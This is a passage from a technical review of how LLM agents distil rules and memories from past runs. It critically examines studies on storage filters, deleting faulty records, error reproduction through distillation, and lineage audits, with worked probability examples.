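Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to incidental failures, and a short calculation supports this. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, the chance of at least one success and one failure is about 41% in five runs and 61% in nine. With more runs, the system therefore finds more pairs in which the failure was a rare accident, and it writes a lesson from each. The same table also shows that they chose five runs after seeing the held-out results, so 55.0% is probably slightly too high.

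Even a good pair of runs doesn't establish the cause, because the runs usually differ in many steps and the first difference may be harmless. Showing that a particular step mattered would require repeating the run with only that step changed. SkillCAT instead has a model decide which step mattered, and that model can make the same kind of mistake as Trace2Skill's analyst, which sees only the logs.

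SkillCAT does try out each proposed change by repeating the task with the change in place. It scores the four possible results:

| Before | With the change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Success | 3 |
| Success | Success | 2 |
| Failure | Failure | 1 |
| Success | Failure | 0 |

The system keeps changes that score at least 2. Both passing results require success, so a change passes whenever the agent succeeds on that attempt. A useless rule therefore passes as often as the agent would have succeeded without it. If the agent can export the sales report in 80% of its attempts, the rule about the date filter has an 80% chance of passing. The check is still valuable, since accuracy fell to 26.0% without it, but it is better at removing harmful rules than at identifying unnecessary ones.

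A system can also let the model give no explanation. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, a 2026 paper, the prompt for comparing runs includes the label "no_systematic_difference" for pairs that do not support a causal contrast. It also instructs the model not to "merely say that one received reward and the other did not". A model might still invent a cause instead of using this label, but the prompt doesn't force it to.

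### Finding where a run went wrong

A failed run often begins well. If a model reads the whole run as a failure, it may write rules against steps that were perfectly good. Feng, Wang and Sun (2026), in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*, therefore look for the step at which the agent stopped making progress. Their system, SkillPivot, gives each step a score:

V = 0.4 × execution + 0.3 × progress + 0.3 × novelty

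Execution measures whether the tool call worked and returned something usable. Progress is how much closer the result came to the correct answer than any earlier result, measured by embedding similarity. Novelty is 1 minus the similarity between the current action and the most similar earlier one.

For example, a new query that works might score 1 for execution, 0.2 for progress and 0.6 for novelty, which gives 0.4 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.64. A failed repeat of an old query might score 0, 0 and 0.1, which gives 0.03. SkillPivot takes the step with the lowest score as the turning point if the scores stay low afterwards.

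A stronger model, the "teacher", then continues from that point. If it succeeds, the system compares the teacher's ending with the original one and writes a rule about the difference. Unlike SkillCAT's pairs, the two runs share an identical beginning. A successful continuation also proves that the beginning had not made failure inevitable.

The teacher succeeded much more often when it continued from SkillPivot's turning points (56.2% of attempts) than when it continued from random points (38.1%) or restarted the task (35.7%). Feng and colleagues also asked three language models whether the turning points looked reasonable. A majority of the models approved 70.8% of SkillPivot's points and 13.3% of the random ones. No humans judged the points, and one of the three models was the teacher itself.

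Another comparison shows that a plausible explanation may be of little use. When a language model picked the turning point just by reading the failed run, the judges approved 70.6% of its choices, almost the same share as for SkillPivot. But the teacher succeeded from only 45.3% of those points.

The teacher's success doesn't reveal what the original agent did wrong, because the teacher could have succeeded for other reasons: it is a much larger model, it is shown the whole failed run as a warning, and it receives a hint after each step. When Feng and colleagues used a teacher of the same size as the original agent, its success rate was 37.4%. The turning point may also come later than the real mistake. An agent that misreads a date at the second step could run several useful-looking searches before its score drops. Since the progress score uses the correct answer, SkillPivot has the same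 limit as Trace2Skill's better analyst.

On ToolQA, a set of questions that require tools to answer, SkillPivot's rules raised the average success rate from 53.2% to 59.4%. That average includes questions the system had learned from. Feng and colleagues divided the questions into six groups and added one group at a time, so their results also show how the rules did on questions the system had not yet used. The gain on these unseen questions was unsteady. Success on the sixth group was 54.6% with the original rules, 58.9% after the system had learned from three groups, and 54.8% after five. It rose to 59.6% once the system had learned from the sixth group too.

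In the same study, rules that a model wrote by reflecting on whole failed runs did worse than the original rules. ExpeL also lost accuracy when its distillation step used the agent's own reflections.

### Telling a bad rule from bad luck

When Ni and colleagues added rules to a library one at a time, one addition turned 57 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures. Another fixed 26 tasks and broke 46. The researchers interpret the new failures as side effects of the rules, but also report that most were unrelated to the added rule's subject. Some may have been due to chance, because an agent that behaves differently from run to run will pass some tasks it failed before and fail some it passed, even if its library hasn't changed.

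Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, address this with a technique from software debugging. Programmers can run many tests and look for lines of code that failing tests use often and passing tests rarely use. Ge and colleagues treat each run of an agent as a test and each action as a line of code. Their system, SkillMorph, runs every task three times and gives each action a a suspicion score:

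s = N⁻ / √(F × (N⁻ + N⁺))

Here N⁻ is the number of runs in which the action counts as evidence of failure, N⁺ is the number in which it counts as evidence of success, and F is the number of runs with any evidence of failure. An action that causes an error counts towards N⁻ even if the agent later recovers and succeeds. The system adjusts the counts for changes since the previous round of revisions, then adds them up across tasks.

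In the README example from the previous section, eight of 40 runs failed. An action that occurred in six of those failures and in no successful run would get a high score, 6/√(8 × 6) ≈ 0.87. Reading the README occurred in 6 failures and 24 successes, which gives 6/√(8 × 30) ≈ 0.39. Going straight to the code occurred in 2 failures and 8 successes, which gives 2/√(8 × 10) ≈ 0.22. Both habits had an 80% success rate, but reading the README scored higher because it was more common. The score can help decide which actions to investigate first, but it doesn't estimate their effects.

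SkillMorph then has a model trace each suspicious action to the text that may have led to it. In one example, an agent loaded a document into a temporary database through one connection and searched for it through another. The search failed because the data was not available through the second connection. The agent had earlier read a reference file that had no rule about sharing such connections. SkillMorph added a rule, and the revised guide also prevented the same failure on a task the system had not learned from.

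On software tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench that SkillMorph had not seen, it raised the share of successful runs from 75.4% with the original guides to 92.2%. The agent solved 88.4% of tasks in all three test runs, up from 68.0%. SkillMorph made results worse on 9 of the 490 tasks, compared with 36 for the strongest competing method.

Most of this gain did not depend on the more careful diagnosis. The share of successful runs reached 87.7% with one run per task in each round. It reached 87.4% when the system skipped tracing, the search for the responsible text, and wrote revisions directly from the suspicious actions. Repeated runs and tracing each added about five points, a useful amount but much less than the total improvement of 17 points.

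An agent loads a guide as a whole, and Ge and colleagues point out that its trajectory doesn't record which instructions it followed. The link between an action and a passage is therefore a model's judgement, as is whether an action caused an error in a successful run. SkillMorph revises the guide for up to ten suspicious actions in each round. If the agent does better in the next round, the revisions probably helped as a group, but some of the explanations behind them may still be wrong.

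## Three agents that copied their past mistakes

Many agents store their past runs instead of distilling them into rules, and later put the runs most similar to the current task into the prompt as examples. If one of those runs was wrong, the agent may copy the error. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this copying in controlled experiments in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*.

The study covered three agents. The medical agent, EHRAgent, writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. It worked through 2,392 questions, with four past runs in the prompt each time. The driving agent, AgentDriver, plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It planned 2,000 paths, each with one past run as an example, and a plan counted as a success if it was within 2.5 metres of the dataset's path on average. The network agent reads measurements of internet traffic and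 picks the matching label from a list of 34, most of them types of attack. It labelled 1,200 samples, with three past runs each time. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

Each stored record contained a task and the agent's output, which was code, a path, or a label with its reasoning. Nothing in the record showed whether the output was right, so a failed run looked much like a successful one in the prompt.

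### Four storage policies

Xiong and colleagues gave each agent a starting memory of 100 or 180 examples and varied only which new runs it stored. They compared four policies: storing no new runs (fixed memory), storing every run, storing the runs that a model judged successful (the LLM filter), and storing only the runs whose output matched the correct answer (the strict filter). The researchers call the strict filter "human evaluation", but a program compared the outputs with the correct answers.

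The table gives each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Policy | Medical | Driving | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| LLM filter | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

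The medical and driving agents did worse when they stored everything than when they used a small fixed memory. For the network agent, the two setups differed by only 0.25 points, or three samples out of 1,200, which is no real difference. All three agents did best with the strict filter.

The LLM filter nearly doubled the medical agent's success rate compared with fixed memory, but it left the driving agent 3.5 points below its fixed-memory rate. The two agents had quite different filters. The medical agent's relied only on the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, so it let through many errors. The agent stored about 1,780 new runs but answered about 750 questions correctly, so at most 42% of the stored runs were right. That could still be well above the 13% or so that were right when it stored everything. The growing memory also gave the agent examples closer to each new question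 than the original 100.

For driving, a model judged whether the planned path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed in the drivable area and avoided collisions. A path could pass all three checks and still be too far from the one in the dataset. The LLM filter also had a higher baseline to beat here, because the driving agent already succeeded 40% of the time with its fixed memory. The two filters left the driving agent with almost the same number of records (1,161 and 1,178), but its success rates differed by 14 percentage points, so the difference must come from which runs it stored.

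### Evidence that the agents copied

Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each task was to the retrieved one, and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. For the medical agent, they used embeddings to compare the questions and a plagiarism detector to compare the code. For all three agents, the more closely a task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the output tended to resemble the stored output. The researchers call this the *experience-following* property.

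This correlation alone doesn't show that the agents copied. Two nearly identical questions usually have nearly identical answers, so a competent agent would write similar code for both even without a memory. The researchers also correlated running averages, and two averages that both rise as the memory fills will be correlated whatever makes them rise.

Their next experiment is better evidence because it changed the stored outputs directly. For each driving task, the agent received the same retrieved example as before, but with the correct path instead of the one it had planned. Since the retrieved task was the same, the difference in success measures the harm done by errors in the stored paths.

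The agent did better with the corrected examples from early on. The gap widened over time both when the agent stored everything and when it used the LLM filter. With corrected examples, these two policies performed about equally well, although one had almost twice as many records. The extra records therefore helped little, even without errors. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the paths in a fixed memory, and success dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

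With the strict filter, the agent started below its error-free counterpart but gradually caught up, and overtook it after about 2,000 tasks. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese reading group, suggests that some of the agent's own paths may have been better examples than the human drivers' paths, which are not necessarily the best ones.

The gap would widen whether or not old errors led to new ones. The driving agent's memory began with 180 examples from the training data and then filled with the agent's own runs, so the share of wrong records would rise even if every new error were independent of the old ones. To test whether old errors led to new ones, the researchers would need to check whether runs that retrieved a wrong path were more likely to add another wrong path than runs on similar tasks that retrieved a correct one.

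A simple calculation shows how much harm copying could do. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time when the retrieved record is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If m is the share of correct records in memory, its success rate is

s = 0.5m + 0.2(1 − m)

If the agent stores everything, m drifts towards s, and the success rate settles where s = 0.2 + 0.3s, at about 29%. Now suppose a filter keeps every success but also lets through half of the failures. Then

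m = s / (s + 0.5(1 − s))

and the success rate settles at about 36%. Only a perfect filter keeps it at 50%. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the benefit of finding closer examples as the memory grows.

### Deleting records by their past usefulness

A filter that judged every outcome correctly would still store some bad examples. It would keep the run with the sales report and the needless date filter, because that run succeeded. Xiong and colleagues use the term *misaligned experience replay* for records that resemble the current task but give little useful guidance for it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress in the published version of the paper, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, that such records can seem correct and still mislead.

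They tried three ways of removing records. One deletes those that the agent has rarely or never retrieved over the last 200 or 300 tasks. Another looks at how the agent did on the later tasks for which it retrieved a record. Once the agent has retrieved a record about five times, the system calculates

average usefulness = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k) / k

where each u is the result of one of those tasks, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. It deletes the record if the average is at or below a threshold, which was 0.7 for the medical agent with the strict filter.

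The combined policy deletes a record that fails either test. The formula in the 2025 version requires a record to fail both, but the researchers can't have used that rule, because the combined policy left fewer records than either test alone. Ida's slides on the published version also join the two tests with "or".

These are the results with the strict filter:

| Agent | No deletion | Rarely used | Low past usefulness | Combined |
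|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.89% (1,012) | 39.04% (302) | 42.65% (784) | 42.88% (248) |
| Driving | 50.94% (1,178) | 50.94% (467) | 51.81% (846) | 49.81% (323) |
| Network | 63.33% (860) | 61.83% (148) | 67.67% (755) | 63.50% (82) |

Deleting records with low past usefulness raised success for all three agents. Deleting rarely used records saved a lot of space with little or no loss. Combining the two policies saved the most space and left the network agent with fewer records than it had started with.

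With the LLM filter, deleting stored runs by past usefulness sometimes lowered success rates. The network agent's rate fell from 60.67% to 53.08% and the driving agent's from 37.04% to 34.02%, while the medical agent's rose by less than a percentage point. The same LLM judge decided which runs to store and which to delete, so its mistakes affected both decisions. The published version describes later task results as "free quality labels for stored memory", but this holds only if the system can determine how those tasks ended.

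The system can delete useful records even when the results are accurate. Suppose one record raises the agent's success rate on hard questions from 20% to 40%, and another makes no difference on easy questions, which the agent gets right 80% of the time anyway. With a threshold of 0.7, the system deletes the first record, because the agent still fails most of the hard questions, and keeps the second.

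In *When to Forget*, Simsek (2026) tested a similar score in simulations where the true usefulness of each memory was known. When retrieval was random, the score ranked memories well, and its rank correlation with true usefulness was 0.89. In a simulation where task difficulty distorted the results, the correlation was about −0.33, so the score tended to rank useful memories below useless ones. Looking only at hard tasks raised the correlation to a weak 0.14. A useless memory can also earn a high score if the agent keeps retrieving it alongside a useful one.

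Chance also matters when a system judges a record on five retrievals. If the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it retrieves a record, it still has a 26% chance of succeeding on three or fewer of the first five, and a system with a threshold of 0.7 would then delete the record. *RefCon* (2026) also uses a minimum number of retrievals and a threshold for average usefulness, so it has the same two problems.

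### Changing tasks and limited memory

Xiong and colleagues also tested how the agents handle changing work by sorting the medical and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and giving the agents one group after another. Overall, the agents did almost as well as when the tasks came in mixed order. On the medical tasks, the combined policy did better than deletion by past usefulness alone, perhaps because it also cleared out records that the agent no longer used.

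No group came back later, so the agents never needed the lessons they had deleted. *Closing the Feedback Loop*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, describes a dilemma that this setup leaves out. Keeping outdated lessons does harm while conditions are different, but deleting them hurts the agent if the old conditions return.

In another test, the researchers limited the medical agent's memory to 100 records, the number it started with. If the memory exceeded this limit after a task, the system first removed rarely used records and then, if necessary, the one with the lowest average usefulness. With the strict filter, the agent still did much better than with 100 fixed examples.

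### How far the results reach

The strict filter gives a rough upper limit on how well a reviewer could do by checking only whether each output is right, since real reviewers make mistakes and often lack the correct answer. A reviewer who also read the steps of a run might notice unnecessary ones. No person reviewed anything in this study, whose *Responsible NLP Checklist* reports no human annotators or subjects (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

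The agents stored past outputs, not rules, so the study can't show what happens when an agent writes an error into a new rule. The main model was also small and is now old. The 2025 version repeated some of the driving tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found similar trends, but it tested only fixed memory and the strict filter, so it doesn't show whether storing everything harms those stronger models.

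The published version adds better LLM judges and a fourth, synthetic agent that predicts the output of a hidden mathematical function. For this agent, Xiong and colleagues could set exactly how large an error each filter let through. Ida's slides give the new success rates, in per cent:

| Policy | Synthetic | Medical | Driving | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 67.53 | 16.75 | 40.11 | 71.50 |
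| Store everything | 55.48 | 13.05 | 32.32 | 59.90 |
| Loose filter (GPT-4o-mini) | 63.18 | 26.19 | 36.92 | 74.00 |
| Medium filter (GPT-4.1-mini) | 65.78 | 32.21 | 40.01 | 68.80 |
| Tighter filter (GPT-4.1-mini, trained as a judge) | 67.35 | 34.66 | 47.37 | 79.50 |
| Strict filter | 70.95 | 38.50 | 51.00 | 85.40 |

The synthetic agent's success rate rose with each tighter filter, which is the clearest evidence that errors in memory caused the losses. Training the judge on 300 examples changed the earlier result for driving, and the agent now did 7 points better than with fixed memory, though someone has to label those examples. Using a newer model as the judge without this training was less reliable and made the network agent worse. The network agent's results are much higher than in 2025, and storing everything now clearly harms that agent as well.

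A later paper, *SEAR* (2026), also shows how badly a filter can fail. A robot agent built its own test of whether it had placed an object correctly, basing it on 16 attempts, including three failures in which nothing had moved. The test then marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. The agent saved this verdict as a fact, and every later session inherited it. That run scored 4.6%. Two runs with the same setup but without the faulty test scored 15.5% and 23.6%, though results in that study often varied widely between identical runs.

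Selective storage has also worked in other settings. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), an agent that tested memories before keeping them had about 20% more successes on 200 household tasks than a version with weaker checks, and its memory grew more slowly.

A memory that includes failed runs can still be better than no memory. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues found that agents that stored every run with its outcome outperformed agents without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ScienceWorld, for example, the scores were 43.8% with memory and 27.2% without. This is compatible with the earlier result because Xiong and colleagues compared storing everything with a set of good examples, not with an empty memory, and their records didn't include outcomes.

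*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that lessons from failed runs helped agents more than lessons from successful runs, and that using both helped most. But when the agent had the lessons without the evidence behind them, lessons from failures also caused the most regressions, at 9.3% and 9.4% on the two benchmarks.

Copying can make results worse even when the stored runs are good. *Demystify the Role of Memory in Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that memory made agents that search through many possible solutions more consistent, but narrowed their search and could leave them with a worse final solution.

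A system built on a much stronger model also includes a precaution against copying. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot and write lessons from its practice runs, with some of its earlier commands as evidence. Its instructions for writing the lessons were to treat coordinates as evidence from one scene, not as commands to repeat in another. The lessons raised its success rate from 46.7% to 81.7% on 510 test scenes.

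## How a deleted rule can be written again

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (October 2026) addresses error reproduction, in which a stored error returns in a new rule. The experiments by Xiong and colleagues did not cover this step.

### One false rule through the cycle

Suppose the agent with the sales report has stored the rule "Always set the date filter on the Orders page before exporting a report", but the filter does nothing.

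1. In November, the agent has four more reports to export. Each time it retrieves the rule, sets the filter, clicks Export and gets the file.
2. The system stores the four runs as successes. Each record includes the filter step.
3. A reviewer notices that nothing supports the rule and deletes it from the library.
4. At the next distillation, a model reads the four November runs. All of them set the filter and all of them succeeded, so the model writes "Set the date filter before exporting a report".

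The new rule repeats the old error but looks better supported, because it came from four successful runs instead of one run with a timeout. However, the agent set the filter in those four runs only because it was following the old rule. An agent that follows the rule never exports a report without the filter, so it never produced the runs that could have refuted the rule.

Deleting the rule stopped its propagation to later tasks but not its reproduction from the November runs.

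Propagation can do serious damage without reproduction. *Hippo* (2026) describes a case from a copy of the GitLab website. The task was to list the repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed, and the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A", although the correct answers named repositories. It failed all eight attempts at each task. A later version of the system hid the answer from the writer and left out lucky successes. Its lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and the agent then succeeded in all 24 attempts. Either change could explain the improvement.

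Those 24 failures at least left evidence against the lesson for a later distillation step to use. The date filter leaves no such evidence, because the exports succeed. Errors that waste effort without causing failure are therefore probably the most likely to come back.

Failing at a task doesn't guarantee that an agent will correct its mistake, either. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates, which the task prohibits. The system rejects the payment. The agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to try the certificates again with the steps reordered.

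### Exposure, regeneration and admission

To analyse reproduction, Wang and colleagues look at a single distillation step and assume that some test has already flagged certain rules as suspect. They divide the chance of reproduction into three factors:

P(a flagged rule with flagged ancestry enters the library) = q × α × η

Exposure, q, is the chance that the distillation step reads at least one run in which a flagged rule was in the prompt. Regeneration, α, is the chance that the new rule is a flagged one, given that exposure. Admission, η, is the chance that the library accepts such a rule.

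With made-up values of q = 0.5, α = 0.3 and η = 0.8, the product is 0.12. An agent that distills 50 rules would add about six flagged rules with flagged ancestry. Different audits lower different factors:

| Audit | Factor it lowers | New product |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.120 |
| Keep runs guided by flagged rules out of distillation | q, from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Check the supposed cause before writing the rule | α, from 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.060 |
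| Test each new rule before storing it | η, from 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.030 |
| All three | | 0.003 |

A model can have a high chance of reading a run made with a flagged rule even if few of the stored runs are. If 13% of the stored runs had the rule in the prompt and the model reads five at random, the chance that at least one of the five had it is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. Deleting the rule doesn't lower this chance immediately, but the chance falls as the agent adds runs made without the rule, so the contamination may be reversible.

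*Hippo* removes lucky successes to lower α. Its judge marked 412 of 7,937 accepted runs as lucky, and in 345 of those the agent had given no answer. On a sample of 194 runs where two human annotators agreed, the judge gave the same label as they did for 183. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, a separate model writes the lesson instead of the agent that did the task, which should lower α, and reviewers must approve the lesson unanimously, which should lower η.

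The formula is an accounting identity for one distillation step. It doesn't show that exposure causes the new error, because a model may also write bad rules from untainted runs. If it does so 20% of the time, an α of 30% means exposure adds at most 10 percentage points of risk. To know whether errors multiply, an auditor would also need to know how many new rules each flagged rule leads to, because α isn't a growth rate.

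The formula also leaves out errors that the distilling model copies directly from existing rules, which many systems show it, without any run in between. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from each batch of puzzles and added them to a store without editing the old ones. Final accuracy was 50.0% when the model could see the old lessons as it wrote and 70.0% when it could not. The model may have copied errors from the old lessons, or it may have written less on topics that they seemed to cover already. In either case, a lineage record should list the rules that the distilling model saw as well as those that the agent had during its runs.

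### Deleting the descendants as well

An auditor with lineage records can remove a rule's descendants along with the rule itself. Research on stored facts and summaries suggests that this is necessary. In *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026), an agent received a secret code, and the system wrote a summary that included the code and then deleted the original message. A single question still recovered the code in roughly two thirds of cases, but never from matched agents that had not received it. Removing or rebuilding every summary derived from the deleted message made the code unrecoverable in the test.

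Ordinary memory systems don't withdraw everything derived from a source when that source is deleted or changed. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such systems by deleting or correcting source items, or changing the tools they described. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. The paper's method withdraws every recorded descendant before trying to repair any of them, which reduces the figure to zero if the lineage is complete. However, after deletions on a tool-use benchmark, it restored working replacements for only 22.4% of the items it considered for repair.

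Many descendants of a false memory don't need removing. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 facts, six of them false, and let them store yes-or-no conclusions. When the researchers corrected a false fact, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on it were wrong. For example, a conclusion of the form "A or B" stays true if A turns out to be false but B holds. But leaving a wrong conclusion in memory cut accuracy on related questions from 99.6% to 90.7%.

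Chae and colleagues also asked a model to record only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. At the greatest depth of reasoning, these records covered about half of all descendants but nearly all the wrong ones. Random records with the same number of links and the same overall accuracy covered only about two thirds of the wrong ones.

Rules in a strategy library are harder to sort than yes-or-no conclusions, which anyone can recompute from their premises by known logic. No similar method determines which rule should follow from five runs. An auditor can use the lineage to decide which rules to test, but descent alone doesn't prove a rule false. *MemTX* (2026) also points out that repair by lineage misses any derivation that nobody recorded. In the November example, an auditor could keep the four runs as a record of what happened but exclude them as evidence about the filter.

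### Writing guidance for one task and throwing it away

Wang and colleagues propose a more radical remedy called Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps its runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it can write guidance from similar past runs, which it discards when the task ends.

The agent chooses among four ways to use its records. It can read up to five past runs as they are, extract action patterns from successful runs, draw up an overall plan from successful runs, or write warnings from failed runs with one success for contrast. To choose, it looks up the ten most similar tasks in a log of earlier choices. Each entry in the log has a reward

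r = y − λκ

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, κ is 1 if the agent made an extra model call to write guidance, and λ is the cost of that call. The agent averages the rewards for each option, giving more weight to similar and recent tasks, and adds a bonus for options that it has rarely tried:

score = average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of log entries it looked up, n is the number of those that used the option, and c sets the size of the bonus. The paper works through an invented task of heating an egg and putting it on the dining table, with N = 10, c = 0.5 and λ = 0.2:

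| Option | Uses | Average success | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past runs as they are | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Action patterns | 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Overall plan | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Warnings from failures | 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

The agent picks the warnings. It reads three failed runs. In one of them, it had tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. It writes three warnings, including "Do NOT heat an object unless you are holding it". It then heats the egg and puts it on the table in six steps. The system stores the run, the chosen option and the outcome, and deletes the warnings.

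No rule can enter the library under this design, so η is zero, but the date filter could still survive. An agent with the four November runs in its store may write "set the filter first" for every new export, follow its own advice and store another run with the filter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this indirect route, but their formula can't measure it because q counts only rules that were once stored. An agent that rewrote the same false advice every day would have a q of zero. Discarding the guidance also removes what an auditor would want to read, unless the system keeps a copy in a log that the agent never sees.

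### Results after ten rounds

The main experiment ran three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks (134 for ALFWorld, 100 for WebShop and 60 for ScienceWorld). They repeated the whole experiment three times.

The table gives the success rates after the tenth round, in per cent, averaged over the three benchmarks.

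| Model | Runs only | Rules only | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.6 | 33.0 | 25.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 59.6 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Temporary guidance did best on average and in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. It used about as many model calls per task as the alternatives, 9.3 compared with 9.5 to 10.2.

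The averages combine models that behaved differently. With Gemma, the strongest of the three on these tasks, storing both runs and rules worked better than storing runs only and almost as well as temporary guidance. Most of the damage from storing both occurred with Llama, an older model. On ScienceWorld, the Llama agent with both stores made only 1.2 model calls per task and succeeded 7.2% of the time, so most of its runs must have ended almost immediately. Something in its prompt may have made it stop, which is a different problem from following a false rule.

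Temporary guidance also differs from the other designs in how it selects runs and uses failures. A closer comparison keeps the method of writing guidance the same and changes only whether the agent discards the guidance or stores it for later tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Discard | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
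| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance was better than keeping it in all four cases. With Llama on ALFWorld, an agent that kept its guidance did no better than one with no memory (29.3%). But this comparison can't separate reproduction from propagation, because an agent that keeps its guidance can both reuse it directly and write new versions of it. Correct guidance can also do harm, since advice written for heating an egg may be right for that task but misleading for the next one.

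The size of the advantage is less certain than it appears in the main table. On WebShop with Qwen, storing runs only scored 50.7% and temporary guidance scored 54.0%. Wang and colleagues also tried eight other settings for how many records the agent reads and how fast old feedback loses weight. On WebShop, all eight scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, worse than storing runs only. On ALFWorld, all eight still did better than storing runs only. The default settings scored best in every such test on both benchmarks, so part of their lead may come from luck or from tuning on the same tasks.

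Other work supports parts of the result. On ALFWorld, Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared raw runs with lessons written by three existing systems. With every model, an agent that had all the raw runs in its prompt did better than agents given any of the sets of written lessons. It succeeded on 81% to 92% of tasks, depending on the model. Results on AppWorld were mixed.

*Skills on the Fly* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design, which writes a temporary skill for each task. When GPT-5.5 wrote the skills, a smaller model succeeded on 93.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 83.6% when it read the retrieved runs directly and at most 85.8% when it used stored skills that GPT-5.5 had written. When the smaller model wrote the temporary skills itself, it succeeded on 81.4%, slightly worse than with the raw runs. The benefit of temporary guidance therefore depends partly on which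 model writes it. The researchers had also tuned the writing prompt on training tasks, and without that tuning GPT-5.5's skills raised success only to 85.0%.

### What the lineage audit found

The success rates don't show whether false rules return. To find out, Wang and colleagues recorded which stored rules were in the prompt during each run and treated them as the parents of any rule later written from that run. They flagged a rule if the agent had retrieved it on at least three held-out tasks and had succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on those tasks than on the others.

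In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers examined, the audit flagged a larger share of the rules with a flagged parent than of those without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld. We would expect this pattern if flawed rules reproduced, but the paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group, so the gap could come from hundreds of rules or from a handful. The researchers also say they haven't checked the totals against the logs of individual events.

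The flag itself is unreliable. Take a harmless rule on tasks where the agent succeeds 60% of the time with or without it. After exactly three uses, the success rate with the rule can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the audit flags the rule at 0% or 33%. The chance of that is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

The audit would therefore flag a harmless rule about 35% of the time. Waiting for more uses helps surprisingly slowly, because 5 points is such a small margin:

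| Uses of a harmless rule | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 3 | 35% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 30 | 29% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 300 | 4% |

(These figures assume that the success rate without the rule is exactly 60%.)

After three uses, the audit would have about a 65% chance of flagging a rule that lowers success from 60% to 40%. If 20 of 100 rules were this harmful, the audit would flag about 13 of them and 28 of the 80 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

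Acting on such flags can hurt performance. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a system that pruned memories involved in failures. On one long conversation where the agent had a natural error rate of 35%, the system removed 43% of its store and finished 19.5 points below the baseline. The paper's explanation is that a memory can be involved in a failure without causing it, especially when the task is hard.

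Differences in task difficulty could lead an audit to flag both a harmless rule and the rules written from its runs. Random false flags would not by themselves produce this pattern. Task difficulty also distorted the usefulness scores in Simsek's simulations. Suppose half of 100 tasks are easy, with 80% success, and half are hard, with 40%. If the agent retrieves a harmless rule on 25 of the hard tasks, it will succeed on 40% of them and on 67% of the other 75 tasks, so the audit will flag the rule. Rules written from those runs will mostly concern the same hard tasks, so the audit will tend to flag them too. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) proposes to correct for this by intervening on retrieval, for instance by withholding a rule on some of the tasks where the agent would normally retrieve it.

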